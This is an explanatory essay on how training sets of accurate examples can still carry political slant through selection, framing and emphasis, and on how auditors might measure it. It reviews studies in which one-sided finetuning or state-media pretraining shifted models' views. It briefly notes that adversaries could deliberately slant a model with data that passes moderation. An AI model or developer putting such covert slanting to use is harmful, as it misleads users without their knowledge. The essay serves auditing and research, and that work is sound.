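# Detecting ideological slant in training sets built entirely from accurate examples

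## How true examples can add up to a slanted dataset

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting the next word. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the word that actually came next. What the trained model writes therefore depends heavily on the text its developers chose. That text can favour one side of a political dispute even if every statement in it is true. A dataset has a slant if it systematically favours one side of a political or ideological dispute relative to a stated reference, which is the distribution of facts, frames or wording that the person checking the data treats as unslanted.

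Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest, uses more documents than any team could read. Finetuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, often a list of questions with example answers, to fit it to a particular job or subject. These datasets can be tiny. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 examples, with four passes over each set. A dataset audit is an inspection of such data for defects such as private information, errors or slant. The auditor may work for the developer, a customer or an outside body.

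An obvious thing for an auditor to do is check the facts. For slant, this doesn't work.

### A dataset in which every answer is true

Suppose researchers have collected 400 verified findings on tax policy. Supporters of lower taxes cite 200 of them, and opponents cite the other 200. This collection is a fact pool, the set of verified facts on an issue from which a developer could have drawn examples. A developer writes a finetuning dataset of 200 question-answer pairs, each of which accurately reports a different finding. Supporters cite 150 of these findings, and opponents cite the other 50.

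A fact-checker who goes through the pairs one by one passes all 200. The fact-checker would also have passed all 200 if the developer had used 50 and 150 instead, or an even split. The three datasets differ a great deal, but the fact-checker's reports on them would be identical, because the fact-checker judges each pair on its own and the slant is in the proportions. Checking more carefully would only make the fact-checker surer that each answer is true. Some of the evidence of slant is in the 200 findings left out of the dataset, which a fact-checker has no reason to look at.

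A single message can also mislead when its facts are accurate. *RCMN* (Yi, 2026) discusses a post comparing changes in a US poverty measure under Presidents Trump and Biden. The post's figures are correct, but it invites readers to conclude that Trump's policies reduced poverty and Biden's raised it, and it gives too little attention to the pandemic, temporary relief programmes and the choice of poverty measure. Yi defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not its individual statements are true. A well-informed checker could catch the poverty post by reading it, but the slant in the tax dataset is harder to catch because nothing is wrong with any single pair. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the answers models give to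 users, where each rhetorical move may be defensible and the resulting bias is "only detectable in aggregate".

### Selection, framing and emphasis

Selection is the choice of which true facts go into a dataset. The tax dataset, with its 150 and 50 findings, is slanted by selection alone. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026), which tests how language models summarise a fixed pool of favourable and adverse facts, scores selection as the share of favourable facts a text includes minus the share of adverse facts it includes. The tax dataset scores 150/200 − 50/200, or 0.5. A score of 0 means even coverage, and 1 means that all the favourable facts are included and none of the adverse ones are.

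Framing is the wording, explanation and moral context that a dataset gives to a fact it includes. Most Democrats in Congress call the US federal tax on the assets of people who have died the "estate tax", while most Republicans call it the "death tax". Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, quote a senior Republican staffer who explained that the party trained its members to say "death tax" because it sounds like something that hits everyone, whereas "estate tax" sounds like something that hits only the wealthy. A developer could swap one name for the other throughout the tax dataset without changing any findings. A single adverb can also change the framing. Giannouris and colleagues give the example of a maximum of $8,900 that becomes "just $8,900".

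Emphasis is how much space, repetition, prominence or training weight an included fact gets. A developer could pick 50 findings from each side, giving a selection score of zero, and then write three differently worded pairs for each finding that favours lower taxes but only one for each finding against. The model would again train on 150 pairs favouring lower taxes and 50 against. An auditor would find this imbalance by counting pairs, but not by counting distinct facts.

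In practice the three tend to occur together. In *The Market for News*, an economic model of why newspapers slant their stories, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2004) imagine two reports on a rise in US unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One has a headline about recession fears, says that the number of unemployed grew by 200,000 to reach 6.3%, quotes a gloomy economist and includes a photograph of a queue for benefits. The other announces a turnaround, says that unemployment inched up "just .2%", and quotes a stock market strategist who thinks it a good time to buy. Neither contains a falsehood, but the first omits the starting rate and the second omits the level, so each leaves out a number that would have tempered its story.

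The order and wording of facts may contribute as much to slant as the selection of facts. When Giannouris and colleagues gave 12 model configurations an institutional goal, such as encouraging people to sign up for a financial product, the models seldom left out the adverse facts and mostly changed the order of the facts and the language around them. Developers often have a stronger model write their finetuning answers, as Graham and colleagues did, so a slanted instruction to that model might well produce a dataset with equal numbers of facts on each side but slanted wording.

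### Falsehood, opinion and intent

Slant and falsehood can occur separately. The tax dataset is accurate but slanted, and a dataset with careless errors in both directions is inaccurate but may have no slant. The distinction is sometimes unclear. *Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider et al., 2025), which presents a tool that labels the topics, tone and political lean of news articles, notes that one outlet may call a protest a "riot" where another calls it a "peaceful demonstration". If nobody at the protest was violent, "riot" is arguably false as well as loaded. If a few people out of thousands threw bottles, either description can be defended, and fact-checking does little to settle which is right.

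Slant is also different from openly stated opinion. "Taxes should be lower" is plainly an opinion, so a reader can discount it and an auditor can search for it. Gentzkow and Shapiro left out opinion pieces where they could when they measured the slant of American newspapers, because they wanted to study the news coverage. A strong opinion isn't necessarily a bias, either. Phan and colleagues give the example of a person who hates cats but dislikes all animals equally, and so has no bias against cats in particular. For them, bias is a matter of inconsistency, such as caveats that appear on only one side. By that standard, a dataset of fierce editorials could be free of slant if half came from each side and all were equally fierce. The tax dataset is slanted even though it contains no opinions.

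The definition of slant doesn't depend on intent. The developer of the tax dataset may have wanted to promote lower taxes, or may have copied findings from whichever research institute had the best-organised website, but the same 200 pairs would have the same effect on a model. Yi likewise treats a message's apparent purpose and the way it misleads as separate dimensions. Graham and colleagues warn that a company might unknowingly produce a biased model by finetuning on material from its own field, and that an adversary might produce one deliberately with a dataset that passes moderation. One of their own datasets shows how the accidental case could arise in ordinary business. It contains 50 pieces of advice and marketing copy for food supplements. Every claim has research support and every dose is within the range that researchers have studied, but the copy stresses the claims that help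 to sell the product. A firm that commissioned such a dataset would be trying to sell supplements and would probably have no interest in a model's general attitude to medicine.

### Filtering and distortion

Economists who study the news define bias in a way that carries over well to training data. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014), a handbook chapter on the theory of media bias, describes a news outlet as a rule that turns the raw facts it has gathered into a report, and defines bias by comparing two such rules. Roughly, one rule is biased to the right of another if readers who expect the second would shift their views to the right when the outlet switches to the first without telling them. The tax dataset fits this definition because a reader who expects an even draw from the research gets the 150 and 50 instead.

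The chapter divides bias into two kinds. In distortion, an outlet misreports facts it could have reported accurately. In filtering, a report doesn't have room for all the facts, so the outlet must select or summarise them. The chapter's example is the coverage of a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Of three outlets, only Fox News mentioned that US forces had captured eight Iraqis, only the *New York Times* reported the anger of local people, and only Al Jazeera reported that the bodies at the city's hospital were those of civilians. These differences are filtering, but if Fox News had stated that there were no dead civilians at the hospital, at least one outlet would have been distorting the facts.

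Gentzkow and colleagues count needless omission as distortion, so an outlet that has room to report a scandal but hides it is distorting, even if everything it prints is true. They therefore classify Mullainathan and Shleifer's model as distortion, although the newspapers in it never invent anything. Each newspaper receives a series of positive and negative facts and slants upwards by dropping negative ones until the remaining mix gives the impression it wants. A developer could do the same with the tax pool. Keeping all 200 findings for lower taxes and dropping 133 of the 200 against leaves 200 and 67, very nearly the three-to-one mix of the running example. By the chapter's definitions, that developer is distorting, while one who had space for only 200 pairs and chose 150 for and 50 against is filtering. An auditor who has only the dataset usually can't tell which happened, because the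 answer depends on how much space the developer had. Selection, as defined above, covers both.

The distinction still matters, because it shows why slant from filtering has no natural zero point. A truthful report is always at least as useful to the reader as a distorted one, but two filtered reports can't be ranked this way. The facts most favourable to the right are best for some decisions and the facts most favourable to the left are best for others, and Gentzkow and colleagues say that an even-handed selection has "no special normative status". They quote the political economist Anthony Downs, who wrote in 1957 that "all such selection is evaluative to some extent". The definition of slant therefore has to include a reference, and people disagree about what it should be. The tax example avoids this disagreement by stipulating that the pool of 200 and 200 is the reference.

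### What a reader should infer from selected facts

Learning more findings can do harm even if each one is true, and Bayes' rule shows how. In the rule's simplest form, a reader's odds on a claim after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

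Take the claim that lower taxes do more good than harm, and a reader who starts at even odds, 1 to 1. Assume that if the claim is true, two thirds of research findings favour lower taxes, and that if it is false, one third do. Each finding in favour then doubles the odds on the claim, since 2/3 divided by 1/3 is 2, and each finding against halves them. The reader now sees eight pairs from the tax dataset, six for lower taxes and two against, which is the average result of drawing eight pairs from a set with a three-to-one mix. Taking them for a random draw from the research, the reader doubles the odds six times and halves them twice:

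2⁶ ÷ 2² = 2⁴ = 16

The reader ends at 16 to 1, or about 94% confidence. A second reader sees the same eight pairs but knows that the developer fixed the mix in advance and would have shown six for and two against whatever the truth about taxes. For this reader the evidence was equally probable either way. The likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1. (This assumes that the research would have supplied enough findings of each kind in either case, and that the developer did not also pick them for their strength.)

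Reading more misleads the first reader further. If they treated all 200 pairs as independent random draws, they would arrive at odds of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) to 1. Reading the whole pool of 400 findings would have left the same reader at odds of 1 to 1.

Knowing the selection rule can reverse a conclusion. The essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* describes a coin that lands on one side two thirds of the time, but which side is unknown. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Taken at face value, the three heads give odds of 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. But if the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails.

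Most readers suspect a filter but don't know exactly how it works. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may hold a diamond, who must say only true things but can leave some out. A commenter on the essay, "g", worked out a sensible rule for the buyer. If the arguer's points are as good as those a skilled arguer could find when the full evidence is evenly balanced, the buyer should keep the probability of a diamond at one half, and should raise or lower it only if the points are better or worse than that.

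People find it hard to correct for missing examples even when they know exactly how the examples were filtered. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn at random from between 50 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed the other numbers that agreed with the guess and hid most or all of those that did not. Participants had to pass a quiz on this rule before they started. To estimate correctly, they had to allow for the hidden numbers, which averaged 70 after a guess of "above". A substantial share of participants averaged only the numbers on the screen. Reminding participants to think about the hidden numbers cut this neglect by about half, which suggests that those numbers had not come to mind.

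The 200 question-and-answer pairs about taxes contain no record that 150 findings against lower taxes were left out, or why. Training scores a text-prediction model only on how well it predicts the answers it is given. Suppose the questions contain no clue as to which side the answer will favour, and the model gives probability p to an answer that favours lower taxes. Because 75% of the answers in the dataset favour lower taxes, the standard training penalty, averaged over the dataset, is −(0.75 log p + 0.25 log(1 − p)), which is smallest at p = 0.75. The model therefore minimises its penalty by reproducing the developer's mix, whatever the mix in the research was.

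This does not show that the model would treat the case for lower taxes as 16 times stronger than the case against. The model has already seen much other text about taxes in pretraining, and finetuning might only change which findings it recites. But there is evidence that the tilt goes further. Graham and colleagues report that small sets of defensible economics answers shifted GPT-4.1's answers on unrelated political topics, and *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites an earlier finding that political biases in pretraining text carry through to the tasks models later perform.

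## What models learn from accurate but one-sided data

Ideological generalisation is a shift in a model's views on topics absent from its finetuning data, such as when training on tax changes its answers on crime or medicine. Graham and colleagues named the effect and ran the most direct test of it.

### Economics answers that moved a model on other topics

Their main datasets use the same 200 economics questions. A language model wrote a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each question, always in dry academic prose. The researchers filtered by keyword and read the data themselves to keep other subjects out. They then finetuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

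One question is what determines the best tax base for raising revenue. According to the right-leaning answer, the tax base should "minimize economic distortions while maintaining simplicity and enforceability". It then discusses the efficiency costs of taxing capital and profits. According to the left-leaning answer, the tax base should "prioritize both revenue adequacy and distributional objectives". It cites evidence that governments can tax capital gains and inheritances without causing mass avoidance. Neither answer mentions a party or a politician.

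To measure the effect, Graham and colleagues put the same questions to the finetuned model and to the original. The questions covered ten topics outside economics, including criminal justice, the environment, health and cultural taste. An LLM annotator (a large language model that labels texts) scored each answer from 0 for right to 1 for left. For a question p on topic k, the shift is

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, finetuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, original model)

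where s̄ is the average score over repeated answers to the same question. A negative number is a move to the right. Averaging over questions and topics gives one figure for each finetuned model.

The right-leaning set shifted scores by an average of −0.19 and the left-leaning set by +0.17, so a model that had scored 0.55 would end up at 0.36 or 0.72. The right-leaning set had its largest effect on criminal justice (−0.32) and its smallest on cultural taste (−0.13), and in all ten topics the shift was too large to be explained by chance. Answers about everyday matters such as holidays and food also shifted, but less.

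Datasets that a company might commission produced shifts 73% to 90% as large as those from the economics sets. Graham and colleagues built right- and left-leaning versions of a set of 62 business and finance questions, on matters such as pricing and revenue forecasts, which gave shifts of −0.14 and +0.13 respectively. Fifty pieces of workplace advice, written in the voice of a human resources consultant who looks for systemic causes and takes the affected employee's side, gave a shift of +0.15.

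Finetuning on almost anything changes a model somewhat, so the study needed a control. Graham and colleagues used 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, and the scores on these barely changed. The two main shifts also went in opposite directions, which is hard to explain as general damage. The economics-trained models did not get worse at other work either, scoring within one percentage point of the original model on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. A developer who checked only whether the finetuned model still worked would therefore have missed the shifts.

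GPT-4.1 also served as the annotator, so its own leanings could have biased the scores. Graham and colleagues therefore ran OpinionsQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans, which needs no annotator. It compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options with the answers Democrats and Republicans gave. The original GPT-4.1 was closer to Democrats than to Republicans by 0.047. The gap fell to 0.008 after right-leaning finetuning and grew to 0.072 after left-leaning finetuning. These changes are modest and vary by topic. The left- and right-trained models differed by 0.24 on a 2020 survey about guns, but by no more than 0.01 on race, automation and trust in science. The effect is broad but not universal, so the average depends on which topics the researchers chose.

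One-sided training data can also lead a model to give extreme replies to questions that don't invite them. Graham and colleagues asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?" The model trained on right-leaning economics answers gave extreme replies 28% of the time, compared with 1% for the left-trained model and 0% for both the original model and the one trained on balanced answers. The 28% figure is imprecise because there were only eight questions (the 95% interval runs from 7% to 48%), but nothing in the 200 training answers about tax bases and capital levies would lead a reviewer to expect any extreme replies.

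The shifts were smaller in two further experiments. On Gemma-3, a smaller open model from Google, they shrank to −0.04 and +0.09. Graham and colleagues also mixed the economics answers half and half with generic questions about programming and everyday tasks. The leftward shift on GPT-4.1 then fell by about half, to +0.10, and remained detectable in all ten topics, while the rightward shift fell to −0.02 and remained detectable in only two. They attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's existing lean to the left, which they say makes an opposing slant easier to dilute. Neutral material in a dataset therefore offers some protection, but an auditor can't assume that it cancels the effect of a slanted half.

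### How close the answers come to verified facts

Graham and colleagues describe their economics answers as "factually-defensible", which is a weaker standard than verified. An answer is defensible if a competent economist could argue for it, even if no one has checked each claim against the evidence.

The tax answers show how much the two standards differ. The right-leaning answer includes the claim that the compliance costs of defining comprehensive income exceed "any theoretical efficiency gains", and the left-leaning one includes the claim that the welfare gains from progressive taxation outweigh its efficiency costs. Both claims are judgments about a whole literature, and partly about what governments ought to care about, so a fact-checker could not pass either as established. Both answers also include opinions about what a tax base "should" do. A model trained on them is exposed to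 selection, framing and a fair amount of opinion at once, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Graham and colleagues rewrote the answers in the friendly style of a chat assistant while keeping the content. Over the ten topics, this cut the average rightward shift by more than a third and the leftward shift by about a sixth. The academic tone of the original answers must therefore have caused some of the shift, at least in the right-leaning set.

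The music datasets contain hardly any facts. On the choice between country music and hip-hop, the answer in the right-coded set is "Country every time" and the answer in the left-coded set is "Hip-hop, hands down". Training on a hundred short answers like these moved GPT-4.1 about as far across the ten topics as the economics answers did. So a model can shift without seeing evidence about the economy. It may be enough that the answers resemble those of a recognisable kind of person. Graham and colleagues say they don't yet know the mechanism, but their models seem to take on specific personas from the data instead of simply becoming right-wing. For instance, a model trained on the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music moved right on personal relationships and left on the environment.

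If that is how it works, accurate data is a risk to the extent that it reveals its author. The lopsided mix of findings in the tax dataset is a clue to who compiled it. It is probably a weaker clue than a taste for country music, but nobody has measured the difference in these experiments.

Training on the balanced economics answers also shifted the models, which is a different problem. The table includes a forced-choice test in which Gemma-3 picked between a right-coded and a left-coded option on 159 questions, with no annotator involved.

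| Measure | Original model | Right-leaning set | Balanced set | Left-leaning set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift on other topics, GPT-4.1 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Mean shift on other topics, Gemma-3 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.09 |
| Closeness to Democrats minus closeness to Republicans, GPT-4.1 | +0.047 | +0.008 | +0.034 | +0.072 |
| Left-coded picks in forced choices, Gemma-3 | 38.6% | 20.7% | 32.1% | 45.5% |

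The balanced answers moved Gemma-3 further right than the right-leaning answers did, according to the annotator's scores. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-coded implications compared with where the models start. Two-sided answers may instead teach a model to be even-handed. Gemma-3 began at 0.58 on the scale, slightly left of the midpoint, and the balanced set moved it to 0.52. The balanced set also brought GPT-4.1's survey answers closer to those of both parties. In the forced choices, however, the balanced set moved Gemma-3 further from an even split, which doesn't fit this explanation, so the question remains open.

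Whichever explanation is right, the original model is a poor baseline. Relative to the balanced model, right-leaning answers moved GPT-4.1 by 0.14 and left-leaning answers moved it by 0.22. Gemma-3 trained on right-leaning answers scored 0.02 to the left of its balanced version, so the annotator's scores give no evidence that the right-leaning slant itself affected that model. The forced choices do distinguish these two models. The balanced version of the business questions hardly moved GPT-4.1, so the shifts of −0.14 and +0.13 from the slanted versions are cleaner evidence of the slant's effect than the larger headline figures.

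The best test of framing with the facts held nearly constant is on food safety. Graham and colleagues took 100 scientifically accurate answers and had them rewritten in the style of a wellness magazine, keeping the content but describing it in terms of purity and contamination. They then gave the models 40 messages from users with dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, and scored how firmly each model pushed back, from 0 to 1. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.74, the model trained on the plain scientific answers scored 0.82, and the one trained on the wellness version scored 0.58. The rewriting did change some details, since the plain answers name equations and bacteria that the wellness ones leave out, but false examples don't explain the gap. The test compared scientific with credulous framing, so it doesn't show whether political framing would have as strong an effect.

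The supplement copy, with its research-backed claims, is the closest case to accurate but one-sided data. The model trained on it scored 0.59 for pushback and went along with a user who had stopped taking antipsychotic drugs and was reporting grandiose delusions. This is the least controlled of the experiments. No matching dataset gives the same facts about supplements in neutral prose, so the drop in pushback could come from the sales language rather than the choice of claims. Some of the business datasets, which have nothing to do with health, also lowered pushback, the right-leaning one to 0.51 and the balanced one to 0.67. The supplement copy also doesn't fully match its description as research-backed, since one advertisement promises a customer who is about to get married that "you WILL see it".

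A better test would start from a pool of checked facts, hold the tone constant and change only which facts are included. Graham and colleagues did not run this test. Their results make it likely that a dataset built this way would shift a model at least a little, but the figure of −0.19 comes from data that also contained opinion and had a strong voice.

### Scripted news in pretraining

The best evidence on one-sided text in pretraining comes from a study of Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues collected about 530,000 newspaper articles they had traced to government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then looked for this material in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training language models.

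Waight and colleagues looked for copied passages by breaking each document into overlapping five-word sequences and comparing these between pairs of documents, which gave each pair a similarity score between 0 and 1. They counted a score of 0.2 or above as a match, because web pages also contain menus and advertisements and seldom copy an article whole. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One judged 86% of them to involve copying, and the other 95%.

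About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents matched (1.64%), roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Matches were more common among documents that mention Chinese leaders and political institutions, where the share ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword. For football and the weather, the share was close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so an auditor who screened the corpus by web address would miss most of them.

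To test whether state-controlled news in a corpus changes a model trained on it, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news and another on unscripted news from state-controlled papers, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length. They trained a third on general Chinese web text of similar length, without anything that resembled the state material. They then finetuned all three in the same way, mostly in English, so that the models could answer questions.

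The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China, in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the further-trained model's answer was judged more favourable almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if training had made no difference. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. After 64,000 examples, the version trained on general text still described China as an autocracy. The version trained on unscripted news denied that China was an autocracy and described a hybrid system, and the version trained on scripted news called China "a democratic country".

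The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is the useful one for studying slant because both sets cover the same broad topics in the same years and come from papers under state control. If Waight and colleagues had compared scripted news only with general web text, the gap could have come from topic choice, since party newspapers write more about party congresses than the average web page does. Matching removes most of that difference, and the scripted set still had more effect. The remaining differences between the two sets are mainly in wording, framing and the repetition of set phrases.

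It also includes which facts the articles report. The matching used broad categories such as local politics or business and finance, and Waight and colleagues say that articles within a category still differ in subject. Two articles about local politics in 2016 may describe different events, or they may describe the same event but leave out different facts. So the experiment separates topic choice from the rest fairly well, but it doesn't separate framing from the selection of facts within a topic.

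The scripted news was not chosen for its accuracy and may contain false statements, which Waight and colleagues did not separate from the true ones. Their result shows that one-sided text can shift a model in pretraining, but it doesn't show how much of the shift would remain without the false statements.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. A win rate of 80% measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, although rating each answer on its own put the three kinds of text in the same order. The model was trained on the news at the end of its pretraining, when new text probably has the most influence, and there was little other Chinese text in its training to offset it. Translating the later finetuning data into Chinese weakened the effect. Repeating the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B gave broadly similar results.

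Waight and colleagues looked for the same influence in commercial models by asking them about China in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer came from which language, found GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with 53% for questions about other subjects. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models also tended to give answers more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free. Both patterns fit the training-data explanation, but ordinary patriotic writing in those languages could produce some of the difference.

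### True statements with hardly any politics in them

The balanced economics answers moved models without favouring either side, and an older experiment had a similar result with data that was barely political. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models. A reward model scores text, and developers use the scores to train a language model to give answers that score well.

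Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets and three sizes of an open model called Pythia, for 12 combinations in all. The datasets were claims about people and things from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to draw out false answers, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that language models had written. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap usually grew with model size.

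Political content in the training data was the most obvious possible cause. Fulay and colleagues found it in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. They removed it before training, and the reward models still leaned left. They next considered style. If false statements and right-wing statements both contain more words like "not", a reward model could score both lower for that reason. To test this, they trained a simple model that uses only runs of up to three words. On the dataset of facts written by language models, it leaned the same way as the full models, which makes style a good explanation for that dataset. On the other three, its results had no clear relation to theirs. This counts against the simplest stylistic explanations, though a large model can pick up on cues that span more than three words.

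Perhaps the reward models had learned in pretraining which political statements tend to appear alongside accurate ones. That could explain the left lean on climate change, where one side's statements more often agree with the scientific literature. But the truth-trained models leaned left most strongly on labour unions, which is not really a question of established fact, and they leaned right on the death penalty and, slightly, on taxes. The test statements may also have contributed, because GPT-3.5 wrote them and could have made the left-leaning ones sound more like plain statements of fact. Fulay and colleagues left the cause open.

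The study's reward models are small by today's standards, and they only score text, not write it. Their leftward lean still matters for an audit because nobody had tilted the training datasets towards the left. A lean after training on accurate data therefore doesn't by itself show that somebody slanted the data. An auditor needs to know how a comparable unslanted dataset would have affected the same model.

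### How far a shift travels

A dataset slanted on one subject can also shift a model's answers on others. In Graham and colleagues' experiment, the effect was only somewhat weaker outside economics. The right-leaning set shifted GPT-4.1 by −0.23 on new economics questions and −0.19 on other topics. The left-leaning set shifted it by +0.26 and +0.17, respectively.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) found that the effects of finetuning can fade outside the training topics. In one experiment, the researchers finetuned models on conversations expressing liberal or conservative beliefs. The shifts became smaller as the test questions moved further in meaning from the training topics, though the training still affected a separate task that measured gender bias. In the other experiment, the models trained on documents that presented information about factory farming,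 the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis as fact. Their sentiment changed on questions directly about those subjects, but not on loosely related questions or in later tasks. The researchers conclude that stated preferences spread to a model's behaviour more readily than beliefs learned as facts.

That agrees with the strong effect of the music datasets. It is also the best reason to think that the tax dataset would mainly affect answers about tax. But the two experiments differed in format as well as content, since one used conversations and the other used documents like those in pretraining. If beliefs spread because of the conversational format, the facts in the tax dataset could spread too, since it consists of questions and answers.

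*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence about where in a model political stance spreads from one topic to others. It identifies neurons involved in political stance in the middle and later layers of four models. Inhibiting a selected 5% of neurons during finetuning reduced the spread by 20% on average, while the model still took on the intended stance on the training topic. Most of the spread remained, so these neurons are at best part of the mechanism.

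A change in a model's political answers isn't always a slant. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) finetuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on just under 100 examples each. Every example asked for the model's favourite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from coastal US states and the other to name teams from the South. Terry then asked both to rate nine subjects, such as abortion, immigration and the two main parties, from 0 to 9. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative.

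Both models changed a good deal, but in much the same way. They supported both gun rights and abortion more than the original did. The original model had put at least 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, whereas the finetuned models spread theirs widely and sometimes couldn't explain the result. When the coastal model was asked to justify a rating of 9 for abortion, one of its replies was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, where the original tended to disclaim having any, or may have lost some coherence.

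Without Terry's coastal model for comparison, the Southern model's greater support for gun rights would have looked like the conservative shift that Terry had predicted.

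## Choosing the reference against which slant is measured

The tax dataset, with 150 findings for lower taxes and 50 against, has a selection score of 0.5 only because its reference is a pool of 200 findings on each side. If the research had produced 300 findings for lower taxes and 100 against, the score would be 150/300 − 50/100 = 0, because the dataset would contain half of each. With a pool of 450 for and 50 against, the score would be 150/450 − 50/50, or about −0.67, and the same 200 pairs would be slanted against lower taxes.

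The dataset is identical in all three cases, so a slant figure means little unless the auditor also names the reference. The auditor can choose among several references, each resting on an assumption that someone in the dispute could reject.

### Equal shares and false balance

The simplest reference is an even split, with half of the examples given to each side. An auditor can apply it by counting, without judging who is right, and journalists have long followed a similar rule. It assumes that there are two sides and that both deserve equal coverage. This assumption can be badly wrong on questions of fact, as is well documented for press coverage of climate change.

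In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) studied news stories about global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. They took every sixth story, left out opinion pieces, and judged how much attention each story gave to the view that humans contribute to warming and to the view that natural variation alone explains it. Their reference was the position of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Of the 340 stories that dealt with causes, 53% gave the two views roughly equal attention. Another 35% covered both but emphasised the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. The rest were split about evenly between those that emphasised doubt and those that gave only the human explanation.

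This is false balance, and it doesn't require a false sentence, since the sceptics did say what the reporters quoted. A finetuning dataset could repeat the pattern with 100 accurate pairs on what climate scientists have found and 100 on what sceptics have argued. An auditor who used equal shares as the reference would give it a slant of zero.

A rule of equal shares is also open to manipulation. In 1988 and 1989 most stories emphasised the human contribution to global warming, and balanced stories became the norm only from 1990, as a small group of sceptics became prominent in the news. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a leaked industry plan from 1998 to recruit and train sympathetic scientists. The planners would measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. If a well-funded group can create a second side, a rule of equal shares encourages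 it to do so by giving that side half the coverage.

Coverage has since improved. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) examined 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of the 2,662 articles that addressed the causes of climate change, they classed 90% as accurate and 150, or about 6%, as falsely balanced. The newer sample covers more countries and includes letters and editorials, so the 6% is not directly comparable with the earlier 53%. They also counted an article as inaccurate if it blamed humans alone, because the scientific position leaves room for some natural variation. Measured against a reference of this kind, a dataset can either understate or overstate the human role.

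### Evidence, experts and the opposite error

The obvious remedy for false balance is to match the dataset's shares to the evidence. If three quarters of the sound findings favour lower taxes, three quarters of the dataset should too. This requires a fact pool, which takes a good deal of work to build, and it gives every finding equal weight, even though one large study can be stronger evidence than ten small ones. A researcher who spreads one result over three papers triples its count. The pool also depends on what researchers chose to study and could get funded. Some of the dispute is about values, such as how much growth a country should give up for a more equal distribution of income, and counting findings cannot settle that.

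Using expert consensus as the reference lets people who know the field weigh the evidence. It works well when experts have a clear position on a factual question, such as the causes of warming, where McAllister and colleagues cite research putting agreement at 97%. It gives no answer where experts are divided. An auditor may also mistake one side's policy for a scientific finding and mark everyone else as biased, which is the opposite error to false balance.

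Boykoff and Boykoff made this error in the second half of their study, on what governments should do about warming. Of 367 stories, 78% gave roughly equal attention to approaches ranging from cautious and voluntary to urgent and mandatory. Another 11% favoured caution and 11% favoured urgency. Measured against equal shares, the coverage was almost perfectly even. Boykoff and Boykoff called it "seriously and systematically deficient" because they measured it against a scientific consensus that immediate and mandatory action was necessary.

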